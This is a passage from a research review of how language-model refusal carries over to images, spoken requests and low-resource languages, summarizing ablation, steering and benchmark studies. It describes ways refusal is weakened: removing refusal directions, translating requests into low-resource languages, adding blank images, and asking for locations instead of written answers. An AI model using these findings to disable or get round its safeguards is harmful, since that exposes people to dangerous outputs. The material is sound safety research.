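In the same tests, the corrections from Liu and colleagues and Zou and colleagues reached average refusal rates of only 62% and 63%, with large losses on MMBench. But Zhang and colleagues had simplified both methods. For example, their version of Zou and colleagues' method moves every request along one fixed direction, while the original calculates a separate correction for each request. The comparison is evidence that training works better than a fixed shift, but it is weaker evidence about the original methods.

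### How much of the mechanism is intact

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safety mechanism learned from text persists with images, but that harmful image requests fall outside its boundary. There is good evidence that the last steps of refusal still work, because pushing the models along d makes them refuse. In another of their experiments, they trained only the connector between the image encoder and the language model, and average refusal rose from 38% to 71%. The language model's weights didn't change, so the additional refusals must have come from weights that were already there.

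The claim about the boundary is harder to support. In one place the study describes a "text-derived refusal boundary" that remains valid for images, but its method estimates a new boundary for images because the required push differs. If text and images share a direction but have different boundaries, the refusal mechanism is only partly shared.

The way the study measures positions also makes it impossible to tell what caused the difference. In the earlier three-case example, an average safe request would need a push of 3.5 whether the cause was an offset or a raised boundary, and harmful requests would still lie 3 above safe ones. Both causes therefore give the same τ and the same share inside it.

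If the model were losing the separation between harmful and safe requests, the two groups would lie closer together than after a shift alone. Zhang and colleagues' plots show this for images, which agrees with the poor result of Zou and colleagues' retrained probe. So the failure seems to include some loss in the model's ability to recognize harm, not just a shift that carries requests past an otherwise working mechanism.

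### A blank image can make refusal stricter or looser

*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* found that images can make models refuse more or less, whereas the early studies suggest that images push models toward compliance. The paper tested harmful and harmless requests in 22 settings of 17 open models. A blank image made refusal clearly stricter in ten settings and clearly looser in seven. Ordinary photographs had nearly the same effect as blank images, while neutral text of the same length usually did not.

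Two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B show how little a text test can reveal about this:

| Version | Harmless refused: text | Harmless refused: blank image | Harmful refused: text | Harmful refused: blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 50.3% | 77.6% | 96.9% | 98.5% |
| Thinking | 50.8% | 27.8% | 97.5% | 93.4% |

The two versions refuse text requests at almost the same rate, but adding a blank image makes one refuse more and the other less. Their text refusal rates therefore can't predict even the direction of the change.

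In most of the experimental settings, the image came after the request. Tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the activations at the request were the same with and without the image, as was any recognition of harm there. Refusal still changed, so the image must have acted at later positions, between the end of the request and the reply.

Blocking these later positions from attending to the image reversed much of the effect. MiMo-VL-7B refused 93.9% of harmful requests without the image, 67.9% with it, and 96.0% with the image when attention to it was blocked. In Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, adding the average change caused by the image to the last activation of text-only requests raised refusals from 44 to 65 out of 100 harmless requests. Subtracting the same change from requests with an image lowered refusals from 81 to 64. Random changes of the same size had no clear effect.

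In three of the five models, positions along the refusal direction moved the same way as refusal rates, though for MiMo-VL they predicted about twice the actual drop. In the other two, Kimi-VL and a safety-trained version of LLaVA, refusals of harmless requests rose by 19 and 15 points while positions along the direction hardly moved, so a forecast based on the direction would have missed the change.

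### Harm that only the picture shows

MMAligner covers requests whose harmful meaning can be put into words. Zhang and colleagues exclude harm that exists only in the image, because a text model that never learned to refuse something has no mechanism to reactivate. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested pictures more directly. They combined 472 harmful intents with eight image conditions and three kinds of question in ten models. The table shows refusal rates for five of the models. In the last two columns, the question was neutral and only the image carried the harm:

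| Model | Harmful text alone | Harmful text and harmful picture | Harmful picture only | Harmful writing in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 76.9% | 62.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 98.1% | 93.4% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5% | 97.5% | 50.8% | 93.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 99.5% | 89.1% | 99.5% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 67.8% | 10.4% | 61.7% |

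All ten models refused harmful pictures less often than harmful writing in an image. The newer models handled this writing well, unlike LLaVA-1.5. This suggests that refusal learned from text can extend to images once a model reads them reliably. Refusal is less predictable for pictures. The two Qwen3.5 versions refused almost every harmful typed request, but their refusal rates on harmful pictures differed by 43 percentage points. A picture can leave the user's purpose unclear, so some of the models may have failed to infer the harmful intent.

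Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends mainly on the typed question. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold* disputes this, but the two studies' measurements agree where they overlap. Both found that a blank image raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal of harmful requests from about 97% to 98.5%. Li and colleagues had chosen requests that models nearly always refuse in text, so a change in the refusal threshold could raise the refusal rate only slightly. The change was visible in responses to borderline harmless requests.

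Li and colleagues tested whether models use the same internal parts to refuse text and pictures by searching for individual neurons that affect refusal. They replaced each candidate's activation with its average on safe prompts and measured how much less likely the model became to open with a refusal. With text prompts, they found 48 to 130 such neurons per model. Silencing these neurons lowered average refusal of openly harmful questions from 92% to 49%, and of harmful pictures with a neutral question from 65% to 46%. A similar search with pictures found at most nine neurons in any model, and silencing those had no consistent effect on refusal of new pictures.

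Refusal of harmful pictures therefore depends partly on the parts of the model that serve refusal of text, but most of it survives without them. Li and colleagues suggest that the rest is spread over at least 50 directions, compared with about five for text. Their evidence for five is weak. Removing five text directions from Qwen2.5-VL reduced refusal by only five points, so those directions can't account for most of the model's refusals. Removing 50 visual directions reduced refusal of harmful pictures by 53 points, but removing 50 random directions also reduced it by 25.

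### Pointing instead of answering

A model can also respond to a picture by marking a place in it, with a point or a box. This task, visual grounding, lets software click a button or a robot reach for an object. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests with the same image and the same question. One version asked for an answer in words and the other for a location. These are the average refusal rates of five models:

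| Kind of request | Answer in words | Location in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | 62.9% | 19.4% |
| Social stereotypes | 75.9% | 16.7% |
| Physical danger around robots | 43.8% | 12.7% |

Every model refused less when asked for a location in the image than when asked for a written answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal rates of the five, but its rate on the robot requests still fell from 86.0% to 39.6%. An empty result or a box around something irrelevant also counted as a refusal, which favored the models. Both versions contained the same picture, so the switch from text to images can't explain the difference. A developer who has tested a model's written answers about images still has to test its responses to location requests separately.

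A higher threshold for refusing explains only part of the failure. On direct harm, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 78.0% of harmful and none of the benign requests in words, but 9.7% of harmful and 1.0% of benign requests for a location. With the usual correction for zero counts, the threshold, c, rises from about 1.1 to 1.8, while d′, which measures how well refusals separate harmful from benign requests, falls from about 3.7 to 1.0.

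Activations also fit this pattern. Along a refusal direction computed from text, harmful requests lay closer to harmless prompts when they asked for a location than when they asked for an answer in words. But on the stereotype requests, VisionReasoner-7B, which writes out its reasoning first, often recognized the problem and still failed to refuse. Its reasoning favored refusal 64.5% of the time, and it then marked a location in more than 99% of cases.

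A model answering in coordinates has no obvious way to refuse, so Shayegani and colleagues also told the models to refuse dangerous requests and gave them placeholder coordinates to use when refusing. This raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal of robot requests for a location from 39.6% to 73.2%. Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal on direct harm rose from 9.7% to only 39.5%, and its refusal of benign questions in words rose from zero to 43.7%.

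Training on refusals in the new form worked better. Training Qwen3-VL-8B on a mixture of refusals, benign examples and ordinary location tasks raised its refusal rate on direct-harm requests for a location to 96.5%. Its refusal rate on the robot requests, which were not in the training data, rose from 4.9% to 68.9%. Accuracy on ordinary location tasks barely changed.

Refusal transferred unevenly between requests for answers in words and requests for locations. When the safety examples used only answers in words, refusal of direct-harm requests for a location fell to 1.8%, below its starting point. When they used only locations, refusal reached 94.2% for locations and 95.6% for answers in words. The locations-only mixture had 100 refusal examples and the words-only mixture had 20, so the amount of data may explain some of the difference. The model trained only on locations also refused 55.0%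 of harmless questions in a separate test, up from 15.3%, so part of its improvement on answers in words came from refusing more often in general.

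## Refusal when the request is spoken

A request read aloud contains the same words as the typed version. If a speech model is built on a safety-trained text model and its audio front end conveys the words accurately, refusal should therefore carry over.

In some models it does. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, gave ten models 520 harmful requests as text and as synthetic speech. They counted the replies without a refusal phrase and had GPT-4o judge separately which replies were harmful. These are the percentages for five of the models, with a neutral voice:

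| Model | No refusal: typed | No refusal: spoken | Harmful reply: typed | Harmful reply: spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| DeSTA2.5 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.9 | 8.5 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| SpeechGPT | 8.9 | 34.6 | 19.0 | 17.5 |
| SALMONN 7B | 19.8 | 82.7 | 23.7 | 34.2 |

Refusal transferred almost completely in Qwen2.5-Omni and in DeSTA2.5, which has a frozen text model and also receives a transcript. SALMONN refused most typed requests but few spoken ones, though at least 48% of its replies to speech were neither refusals nor harmful. SpeechGPT also refused much less often when requests were spoken, but its harmful replies did not increase. Both models may often have failed to understand the recordings, so their missing refusals are weak evidence about whether refusal transfers.

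### Where refusal of speech depends on the text model

In a September 2026 study, Foo and Lee tested whether refusal of spoken requests comes from the front end or the text model. They made 588 pairs of recordings covering 14 categories of harm. Each pair used the same synthetic voice for a harmful request and a benign one on the same subject, such as writing malware and containing it.

They measured refusal by the model's first output token, using fixed lists of refusal openers ("I'm", "Sorry") and compliance openers ("Sure", "Here"). The refusal margin is

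G = log( total probability of refusal openers / total probability of compliance openers )

Qwen2.5-Omni had an average margin of 6.85 on harmful recordings, which makes the refusal openers about 940 times as likely as the compliance openers.

Foo and Lee then computed a difference-in-means direction at several places in the model, using ten of the harm categories. They removed it at one place at a time and measured the margin on harmful recordings from the other four categories:

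| Place in Qwen2.5-Omni | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| Connector between audio encoder and text model | −0.013 |
| Connector, removing 16 directions at once | −0.14 |
| Layer 8 of 28 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |

Removing the direction at layer 16 lowered the average margin to −0.25, close to even odds. Removing random directions changed it by at most 0.02 anywhere. In the other four models, removing the direction also had large effects in the middle and later layers of the text model and little effect at the interface.

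The audio pathway still matters. When Foo and Lee replaced the encoder's output with zeros in 16 recordings, the margin fell by 4.7. The connector has to deliver enough information for the text model to recognize a harmful request, but this may take the form of words spread over many positions, without any single direction for harm. The text model can then detect the harm from the words, as it does with typed input.

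Fine-tuning experiments also suggest that refusal of spoken requests depends on the text model. Roh and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, note that audio encoders usually stay frozen during fine-tuning, yet changes in the text model's late layers can still weaken refusal. They attribute this to refusal boundaries that come from text training and that no audio safety data has reinforced.

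### How much of the direction text and speech share

If speech models inherit refusal, a direction computed from typed prompts should also work on recordings. Foo and Lee computed a second direction at layer 16 by giving the text model the same prompts in typed form. Removing this text direction while the model processed speech had 0.99 of the effect of removing the speech direction. Removing the speech direction from typed prompts, however, had only 0.73 of the effect of removing the text direction. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.76.

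A simple model can produce this asymmetry. Suppose that harmful and benign typed prompts differ only along a direction u, which controls refusal, so the text direction is u. Harmful and benign recordings differ along u and also along a perpendicular direction w, which has no effect on refusal, so the speech direction is a mixture of u and w. Removing u from speech removes everything that affects refusal, so the first figure would be 1. Removing the mixture from typed prompts removes only 0.76² = 0.58 of their component along u. The measured 0.73 is higher, so the model is too simple, but it shows how a direction can transfer well one way and less well the other. Son and colleagues found this kind of asymmetry between kinds of refusal rather than between input channels.

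All the main recordings were word-for-word readings of text prompts, so the model may transcribe them internally and apply its text refusal to the transcript. Foo and Lee partly tested this by paraphrasing 47 harmful prompts, and removing the direction still had 75% of the effect it had with the original wording. Shared wording can't explain all of the transfer, but the model could also be transcribing the paraphrases internally.

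There is good evidence that speech models form such transcripts. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) reports that each spoken word can be recovered from the middle layers of models that were not trained to transcribe. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026), erasing the internal text representation made accuracy collapse, while erasing random directions did not. If refusal acts on this transcript, it should transfer to speech when the transcript is accurate and the harm is in the words.

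### What the refusal margin leaves out

Foo and Lee's benign prompts came from templates, while the harmful ones were natural commands, so the direction may partly represent the form of a prompt. When they recomputed it with naturally written benign prompts, the effect at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79. As a control, they computed eight directions that separated benign prompts from other benign prompts. Removing these changed the margin by 0.47 on average, but by 1.89 in one case. Harm itself may therefore account for much less than the original −7.10. The difference between layers is better supported, because the effect at layer 8 was only −0.03 with natural benign prompts.

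A change in the margin also doesn't always change the reply:

| Model | Harmful speech refused | Margin before removal | Change in margin | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100% | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral Mini | 60% | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68% | 2.97 | −4.22 | 24% |
| Ultravox | 83% | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 87% | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

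Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 started with higher margins. Subtracting the change leaves margins of about 5.4 and 2.2, which still favor refusal, so their refusals may have survived because removing the direction didn't push them past the boundary. This check is rough because the starting margins and the changes come from separate runs. Audio Flamingo 3's figure is also less comparable because Foo and Lee computed and tested its direction on the same prompts.

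### Decodable at layer 8 without a single-layer effect

At layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni, a prompt's position along the direction separates harmful from benign recordings almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.997. But removing the direction at that layer changes the margin by only −0.10, about a seventieth of the effect at layer 16. The probe's result alone could therefore mislead a developer into thinking that refusal is determined at layer 8.

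The templates probably made the separation easier, since a probe could succeed by detecting their form. Even if the probe found a real harm signal, removing it could have no effect in this test, because the words of the request remain in the activations and later layers may be able to recompute the signal from them.

Foo and Lee therefore removed the directions at layers 8 to 15 together. The margin fell by 6.01, or 85% of the effect of layer 16 in the same run. Later layers may have been compensating for the loss at layer 8. However, the joint removal included layer 15, which has a large effect by itself, so the result leaves open whether layer 8 matters in combination with other layers.

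### Harm in the words and harm in the circumstances

In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared requests whose words are harmful with requests that are risky only because of the speaker or the surroundings. They tested eight versions of speech models in English and Chinese.

When the words were harmful, models refused spoken requests about as often as typed ones. In English, Qwen3-Omni refused 98.0% of typed and 98.2% of spoken requests, and Kimi-Audio refused 99.4% and 98.5%. Gemini 3 Pro refused more spoken requests (92.1%) than typed ones (82.5%). This part of the test had no harmless requests, so Gemini may have been stricter with spoken requests in general.

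Private credentials, such as account numbers and passwords, were an exception. In English, Gemini 3 Pro disclosed them for 19.4% of typed requests and 81.1% of spoken ones. It recognized them about equally well in both channels, with 74% accuracy for text and 77% for speech. So a safeguard can fail in speech even when the model receives the same words and recognizes the problem.

In the other part of the test, Wang and colleagues used requests that would be fine from a sober, calm adult in a quiet room. A child might ask how to use a power drill, or someone with slurred speech might ask for directions to drive home. A good reply had to mention the circumstance and either give a warning or decline. The models also received a general reminder that voices and background sounds might matter.

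Wang and colleagues checked separately whether models could recognize the circumstance when asked about it directly, and whether they responded well when the transcript stated it in words. The table gives the percentages for two models:

| Model and circumstance | Recognized when asked | Good reply to the recording | Good reply when written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro: child speaking | 83.1 | 39.5 | 85.0 |
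| Gemini 3 Pro: slurred speech | 92.5 | 76.1 | 92.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro: angry speaker | 64.3 | 16.3 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni Thinking: child speaking | 92.0 | 18.5 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni Thinking: slurred speech | 81.6 | 25.9 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni Thinking: angry speaker | 48.0 | 1.3 | 22.0 |

The standard version of Qwen3-Omni, without extended reasoning, recognized a child's voice 90.0% of the time but responded well to only 0.5% of the requests. This is another case of a model not using information it has. With anger, by contrast, both models usually responded badly even when told in writing that the speaker was angry. Most of the recordings were synthetic, but using human recordings of the same scripts for four of the circumstances changed average results by at most 3.2 percentage points.

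Domain adaptation theory applies very differently to the two parts of the test. Suppose a spoken request consists of words w and acoustic circumstances a. Typed training data contain only w. When the words are harmful, the right label depends on w alone, and an internal transcript preserves w. A typed request and its recording can therefore have similar activations and the same label, so refusal transfers through the words they share.

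For the question about the drill, the label depends on a. If the activation preserves only the words, the change from text to speech is a conditional shift, because a question that was always safe to answer in the typed training data is sometimes unsafe to answer when spoken. In a test where equal numbers of adults and children ask the same questions, any rule based only on the words gets half of the cases wrong. The joint error λ for such rules is therefore at least 0.5, however well the text model learned to refuse.

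If the activation also records the voice, as the recognition results suggest, the problem is missing support, because typed requests never produce an activation with a child's voice. Refusal rates on text are therefore no evidence of how the models will respond to that voice. The closest typed example is the same question with a note that the speaker is a child. In many cases, text training taught the models a suitable response to that note, but they often fail to connect the response to the sound. Training on examples in which the right reply depends on the voice might create this connection, but improving refusal of typed requests wouldn't.

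### Real voices in five languages

Most tests of spoken requests use synthetic English voices. *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 speech models and reports that only 8% of the releases included any safety evaluation beyond English. The paper also introduces RedVox, a set of unsafe and stereotyped requests in English, French, Italian, Spanish and German. The public version contains recordings by 26 people.

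Across eight models, 5.1% of replies were unsafe in English and 10.0% in the other languages. Voxtral had one of the largest gaps, with 14% of replies unsafe in English and 28% in Spanish and French. These are all widely spoken European languages, so unsafe replies may be more common in languages with less training data.

RedVox also has written versions of each request, presented alone or with a recording of silence or background noise. Savoldi and colleagues fitted a regression to separate the effects of model, language and input type. Compared with speech, the odds of an unsafe or borderline reply were 0.38 times as high for text alone, 0.66 times as high for text with silence, and about 0.6 times as high for text with noise. Adding a silent recording to the text, which added no content, therefore produced more than half of the difference between text and speech on a log scale.

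This resembles the effect of a blank image, and it means an accurate internal transcript may not be enough to ensure refusal. The effect varied between models and was especially large for Voxtral and Phi-4-Multimodal. RedVox has no harmless requests, so it can't show whether the recordings raise the threshold for refusing or make harm harder to recognize. In its requests, a person reads the harmful statement aloud, but the question asking the model to respond to it is typed, so the results may differ for requests that are entirely spoken.

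Switching from text to speech also has a larger effect in some languages than in others. In Italian, Spanish and German, it raised the odds of a bad reply 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as in English. For French the factor was 1.3, which was not statistically significant. A developer who combined the effect of speech in English with the effect of Spanish in text would therefore underestimate the risk of spoken Spanish.

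### Refusal rates that allow for comprehension

Savoldi and colleagues call a harmless reply "safe by accident" when the model misunderstood the request. GPT-realtime-2, OpenAI's speech model, gave the fewest unsafe replies, at 1.1%, but another 9.9% of its replies were safe by accident. Its safe reply rate is 95.7% if the accidental ones count as safe and 85.8% if they don't. Excluding them from the total gives about 95.2%, the best of the three figures for judging whether safety training transferred.

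Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, apply the same idea to refusal:

comprehension-aware refusal rate = refusals of understood requests / all understood requests

Averaged across 14 categories of harmful speech, Phi-4-Multimodal refused 50.0% of the requests it understood, and Qwen2-Audio refused 46.2%. Another 39.6% of Phi-4-Multimodal's replies and 41.9% of Qwen2-Audio's were safe answers that weren't refusals. About 10% and 11%, respectively, were harmful or risky.

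Both a low rate of harmful replies and a high refusal rate can hide poor comprehension. *SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026) tested nine models on matched harmful and harmless requests in the same five languages as RedVox. When each recording used only one language, SALMONN refused 72.0% of harmful requests but also 61.8% of harmless ones, a harm gap of only 0.10. It scored below 4% on transcribing speech, although it sorted 54% of recordings correctly into seven topics. Voxtral sorted 73% correctly, the second-best result, but still complied with 46.8% of harmful requests, so its failures are hard to attribute to poor comprehension.

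A model may refuse a request it can't understand, so asking it a separate question about each recording, such as what the speaker wants, tests comprehension better than its reply does. Speech and text should then be compared on the same set of requests, limited to those the model understood. If a model mishears the names of drugs, for example, and those requests are dropped from the speech results but not the text results, the two will cover different mixes of harm.

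## Refusal across languages

A translated request doesn't pass through an encoder or connector, so any change in refusal must come from how the same weights process a different sequence of tokens.

Refusal has long been weaker in languages with little text online, known as low-resource languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies of the problem. An early study, from 2023, got GPT-4 to comply with 79% of harmful requests using low-resource languages as a group, and with under 15% using high-resource ones.

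Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, compared 14 languages using PolyRefuse, a dataset they made by machine-translating English requests. They sent three models the same 572 harmful requests in each language, translated the replies back into English, and had a safety classifier called WildGuard judge whether the model had complied. These are the compliance rates for six of the languages:

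| Model | English | German | Chinese | Japanese | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 11.9% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 14.9% | 22.2% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 3.1% | 5.4% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

The amount of text available in a language doesn't fully explain these rates. Llama complied with 25.0% of harmful requests in Japanese but only 10.0% in Thai, which has much less text online.

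Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and also measured refusals of harmless requests. In the same three models, average refusal of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in ten high-resource languages to 43.9% in six low-resource ones. Their use of GPT-4o-mini as the judge affects the absolute rates. They found that Llama refused 81.3% of harmful requests in German, while Wang and colleagues' compliance rate implies a refusal rate of 96.5%.

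Faruna (2026) estimated in *LSR* that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed model, refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. These figures are only a rough guide. Faruna used 14 requests per language, and the English requests were blunt, while many in the other languages had a fictional or historical framing. A reply counted as a refusal only if it was very short or contained a phrase from a list of English phrases, so a refusal written in Hausa could count as compliance.

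### How one direction can control refusal in many languages

For each language, Wang and colleagues computed difference-in-means directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and kept the one whose removal reduced refusal most. Removing the English direction made models comply far more often in every language. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction worked about as well, bringing compliance close to 90% or higher in nearly all cases. The directions were roughly parallel across languages, so removing one also removed most of the others.

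Adding the English refusal direction to Gemma 2 reduced compliance to 0% in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

Models can refuse much less in some languages than in others even if the languages share a refusal direction, because harmful requests may not lie equally far along it in every language. In the earlier example of lost separation, harmful requests averaged 3 in one channel and 1 in the other, harmless requests averaged 0 in both, and the model refused 93% and 31% of the harmful ones. If the two channels are English and another language, removing the direction puts every request at 0, below the boundary, so the model refuses nothing in either language. The removal test would show perfect transfer despite the large difference in refusal rates.

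Wang and colleagues' method also makes them more likely to find similar directions across languages. They discarded harmful requests when the model's first-token probabilities leaned toward compliance. In a language where the model seldom refuses, this leaves only the few requests it was inclined to refuse. The resulting direction describes refusal when it occurs, but typical harmful requests in that language may look different.

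They attribute the remaining failures to poor separation of harmful and harmless requests, which they measure with the silhouette score. If an activation has an average distance a from others in its own group and b from the other group, its score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average over all activations is near 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap. In Llama, English scores 0.50, Yoruba 0.32 and German 0.22. By this measure, harmful and harmless requests are better separated in Yoruba than in German, yet Llama complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

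The silhouette score is a poor guide here because it uses the whole activation, while refusal may depend on only a few directions. Suppose the means of harmful and harmless requests are 3 apart along one direction, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and both groups vary just as much along 100 other directions unrelated to harm. Typical distances are then about 14.2 within a group and 14.5 between groups, so the score is only 0.02, even though the AUROC along the first direction is 0.98. A high score may also come from a difference that doesn't affect refusal.

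### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the original PolyRefuse, so in October 2026 Ivanova added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

When a model already complies with nearly everything, removing a direction can look effective without doing anything. After Ivanova removed the Tajik direction, the model complied with 92.0% of harmful Tajik requests, exactly as before. Ivanova corrects for this ceiling effect by calculating how much of the possible increase occurred:

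Δ = (compliance after removal − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

Removing the English direction raised compliance in Bashkir from 0.879 to 0.977, so Δ is 0.098/0.121, or 0.81. Applying the formula to all of Ivanova's compliance rates gives:

| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
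| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The English direction controls refusal in all four languages. The Bashkir direction doesn't control it even in Bashkir, where removing the direction made the model refuse more. Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably affect refusal in any language, but this is too strong for Tajik, since removing its direction produced 63% of the possible increase in compliance in Belarusian. The values for Tajik requests are also imprecise because the model initially refused only about 46 of the 572, so a change of two percentage points in compliance changes Δ by 0.25.

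Separation scores mostly followed compliance, at 0.356 for English, 0.169 for Belarusian, 0.065 for Tajik and 0.046 for Bashkir. But the similarity between two languages' directions was a poor predictor of whether a direction from one would work in the other. At layer 30, where Ivanova extracted the English direction, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to it (cosine similarity −0.01), yet removing the English direction still eliminated most of the few refusals in Bashkir. The Bashkir direction may consist mainly of noise or of differences unrelated to refusal, and the refusals that do occur may use the same mechanism as in English.

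The similarity also depends on the layer. It peaked around layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and around layers 20 to 25 for Tajik, so a comparison at layer 30 alone misses both peaks.

Adding the English direction reduced compliance to 1% in Belarusian, 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The model can thus produce refusals in Bashkir and Tajik, but an intervention strong enough for Belarusian often fails in those two languages.

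### The retained component in four African languages

In August 2026, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how far harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili move activations along the English refusal direction. Let r_E be the difference in means between harmful and safe English prompts, and r_L the same difference in another language. They define

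retained component = 100% × (r_L · r_E) / (r_E · r_E)

A value of 100% means that harmful and safe requests in the other language are as far apart along the English direction as they are in English. At 0%, they don't differ along that direction, and a negative value means that their order is reversed.

The retained component equals the cosine similarity between the two vectors times the ratio of their lengths. In the earlier example, where harmful and harmless requests are 3 apart in English and 1 apart in the other language, the vectors point in the same direction but the retained component is only 33%.

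Oppong and colleagues started from machine translations of harmful English questions, which native speakers corrected. The table gives the retained component for these literal translations at layer 16:

| Language | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |

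Swahili in Llama is the only case above 10%. Its cosine similarity with English is 0.46, so r_L must be about 0.59 times as long as r_E.

Native speakers also rewrote each question to fit local culture and usage. The literal translations retained very little of the English refusal direction, and localization changed the share retained by at most 3.2 percentage points. If unfamiliar cultural content had caused the failure, the literal translations should have retained much more than the localized versions. Oppong and colleagues therefore attribute the failure largely to how the models map these languages onto the English refusal direction, though they add that prompt wording also matters.

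The choice of safe prompts weakens this conclusion. Oppong and colleagues took the English safe prompts from a prompt-safety dataset, the Twi ones from a collection of parallel texts, and the rest from instruction datasets. Each difference in means therefore reflects differences between datasets as well as harm. Suppose an activation has three numbers, where the first represents harm, the second a peculiarity of the English dataset, and the third a peculiarity of the Twi dataset. If r_E is (1, 3, 0) and r_L is (1, 0, 3), harm has the same effect in both languages, but the retained component is 10%.

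The same problem affects another of their results. Within each language, the directions for literal and localized questions had cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996. Both calculations subtract the same safe prompts, so the directions could be nearly parallel even if the model represented the two kinds of question rather differently.

The retained component also doesn't match the behavioral measure, the probability that a model produces one of several standard refusals. For literal questions, this probability averaged 3.6% in Hausa and 0.2% in Swahili, even though Swahili had the higher average retained component.

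Some of these failures may occur because the model misinterprets the request. Native speakers found that Qwen misidentified a Twi question as Wolof and answered in French, and that Mistral replied to Amharic with strings that aren't Amharic words. Researchers can test comprehension separately, for example with sentence retrieval, which checks whether a model's activations can be used to match a sentence to its translation.

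### What the dispute over universality is about

Oppong and colleagues present their findings as evidence against a language-independent representation of harm, while Wang and colleagues call the refusal direction universal. Both groups tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, so the choice of models can't explain the disagreement.

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, translated 385 pairs of similarly worded harmful and harmless requests into 17 languages and fitted five perpendicular refusal directions to English activations. The first direction also separated harmful from harmless requests in other languages, but only barely in the lowest-resource ones. In Qwen2.5 7B, the two groups were 9.7 apart along this direction in English and 5.3 apart on average in the other languages. The other four directions separated the groups little or not at all outside English, even though the fitting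 procedure rewarded separation in other languages.

The four studies differ in several ways that affect the answer:

| Study | Languages | Prompts | Layers | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 14, mostly high-resource | Machine translations | Chosen by effect on refusal | Removing and adding directions |
| Ivanova | English and four lower-resource languages | Machine translations, checked by hand | Mainly layer 30 | Removing and adding directions |
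| Oppong and colleagues | English and four African languages | Corrected translations and localized versions | Mainly layer 16 | Positions and angles of activations |
| Ifebi and colleagues | 18, from high- to low-resource | Machine translations of matched pairs | All layers | Probes, positions and angles |

Removing a direction tests whether the refusals that occur depend on it, while the retained component measures whether harmful requests move activations along it. Refusals in a language can depend on the direction even when the retained component is low, as in the example with averages of 3 and 1, so the main findings are compatible.

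Results about harm and refusal may also differ because a model can have separate directions for harm and refusal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. The model's refusal direction was at right angles to its harm direction at every layer. In such a model, recognition of harm could transfer well to a new language while refusal transferred badly.

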